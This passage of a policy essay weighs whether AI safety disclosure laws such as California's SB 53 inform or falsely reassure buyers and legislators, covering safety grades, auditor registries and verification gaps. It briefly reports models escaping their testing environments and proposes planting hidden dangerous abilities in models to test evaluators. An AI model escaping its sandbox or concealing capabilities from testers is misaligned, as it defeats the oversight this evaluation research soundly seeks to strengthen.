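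In this case, though, intermediaries passed on many of the caveats. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the grades relied largely on public material and company disclosures, and that several panel members were already very concerned about advanced AI. It also included Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as relevant to companies choosing a supplier, but warned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

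A C+ is also hardly reassuring. The institute's reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The index probably made many readers more cautious. The risk of false reassurance is greater for someone who learns only that a supplier "ranked first of nine", which is true of Anthropic but leaves out the grade.

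### The defence: "trust but verify"

Those who favour disclosure can accept all the arithmetic and still think policy made without disclosure would be worse. The fullest version of their case is the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, which starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

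Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma. Companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, supply evidence, and legislators use the evidence that passes official checks to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating", and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents disclosure as the information base for later policy.

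On this view, whether today's readers are as confident as they should be is only part of what matters. A document that misleads a buyer may also contain the detail that lets a researcher expose a weak test a month later and a legislator ban the practice the following year. Ending disclosure would not necessarily make readers more cautious either, because they would still see the companies' marketing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it gave customers an assurance but no model card.

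Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. Besides stronger evaluation, they want California to make sure that the government hears about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

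The weak point is verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code give companies' promises legal weight but let the companies decide what to promise and how to verify it. This is overstated for Europe, where the AI Office can now test models itself, but it describes SB 53 fairly well.

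The defence needs checkers to expose most of the unsafe models that get reassuring reports. After the invented reform, there are 12 such models and readers are 97% confident. If readers stay that confident, checkers would have to expose about 56% of the 12 to bring the gap back to 4 points, and about 83% to close it. This assumes that checkers never wrongly accuse a safe model and that every reader hears about the correction before relying on the report. One good review of one company, like METR's in November, provides far less checking than the defence needs.

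California has started to move towards stronger checks. In September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended further measures, which are not yet law. It said that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that the state should require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

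Defenders of disclosure can cite the fact that California followed SB 53 with a second step within about a year. But the governor's announcement attributes the urgency to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and to companies' efforts to have AI build new AI. It doesn't credit the risk documents published under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came to light because the victim noticed it. This history shows that California can strengthen its rules after serious incidents, but it would support the defenders' case more strongly if the second step had been based on something a developer had to disclose.

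The new checks could also give false reassurance. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California is already grappling with evaluators' conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology. If buyers trust the label "state-registered auditor" before auditors have learned to find hidden dangers, the registry could, for a few years, widen the gap between how safe AI products seem and how safe they are.

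### What would show which side is right

Disclosure guards against false reassurance only if someone competent, with access to the underlying evidence, checks a good share of the documents. The results must also reach the people who relied on the documents and lead a company or legislature to change something. If any of these conditions is missing, disclosure mostly just makes people more confident.

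The defence would be stronger if regulators regularly sent back reports and got better tests in return, if developers withdrew ratings after outsiders found mistakes, and if new laws cited problems that disclosures had revealed. There is already a little evidence that outsiders can find such problems, including the STREAM analysts' comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts.

The objection would gain support if reports grew longer while their conclusions stayed the same, if evaluators almost never refused to sign, if companies used "SB 53 compliant" as a selling point, or if legislators cited existing disclosure laws as a reason not to pass anything stronger. According to ARI, Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", so even its supporters would have trouble defending it as a permanent limit on regulation.

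A small number of corrections could mean either that the documents are accurate or that nobody is checking them. The same is true of SB 53's short enforcement record.

Researchers could compare how often readers think unsafe models pass testing with how often they actually do. To measure what readers think, they could show buyers and officials the same system card with and without an outside signature, and ask how many of 20 unsafe models would get such a report. To estimate the true rate, a regulator could train ten models with known dangerous abilities, hide those abilities and put the models through the normal process of testing and sign-off. The chance that three or fewer of the ten would pass is about 5% if the process passes 60% of unsafe models, and about 99% if it passes 10%. Ten models are therefore enough to tell a poor process from a good one, provided that the planted dangers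 are about as hard to find as real ones.
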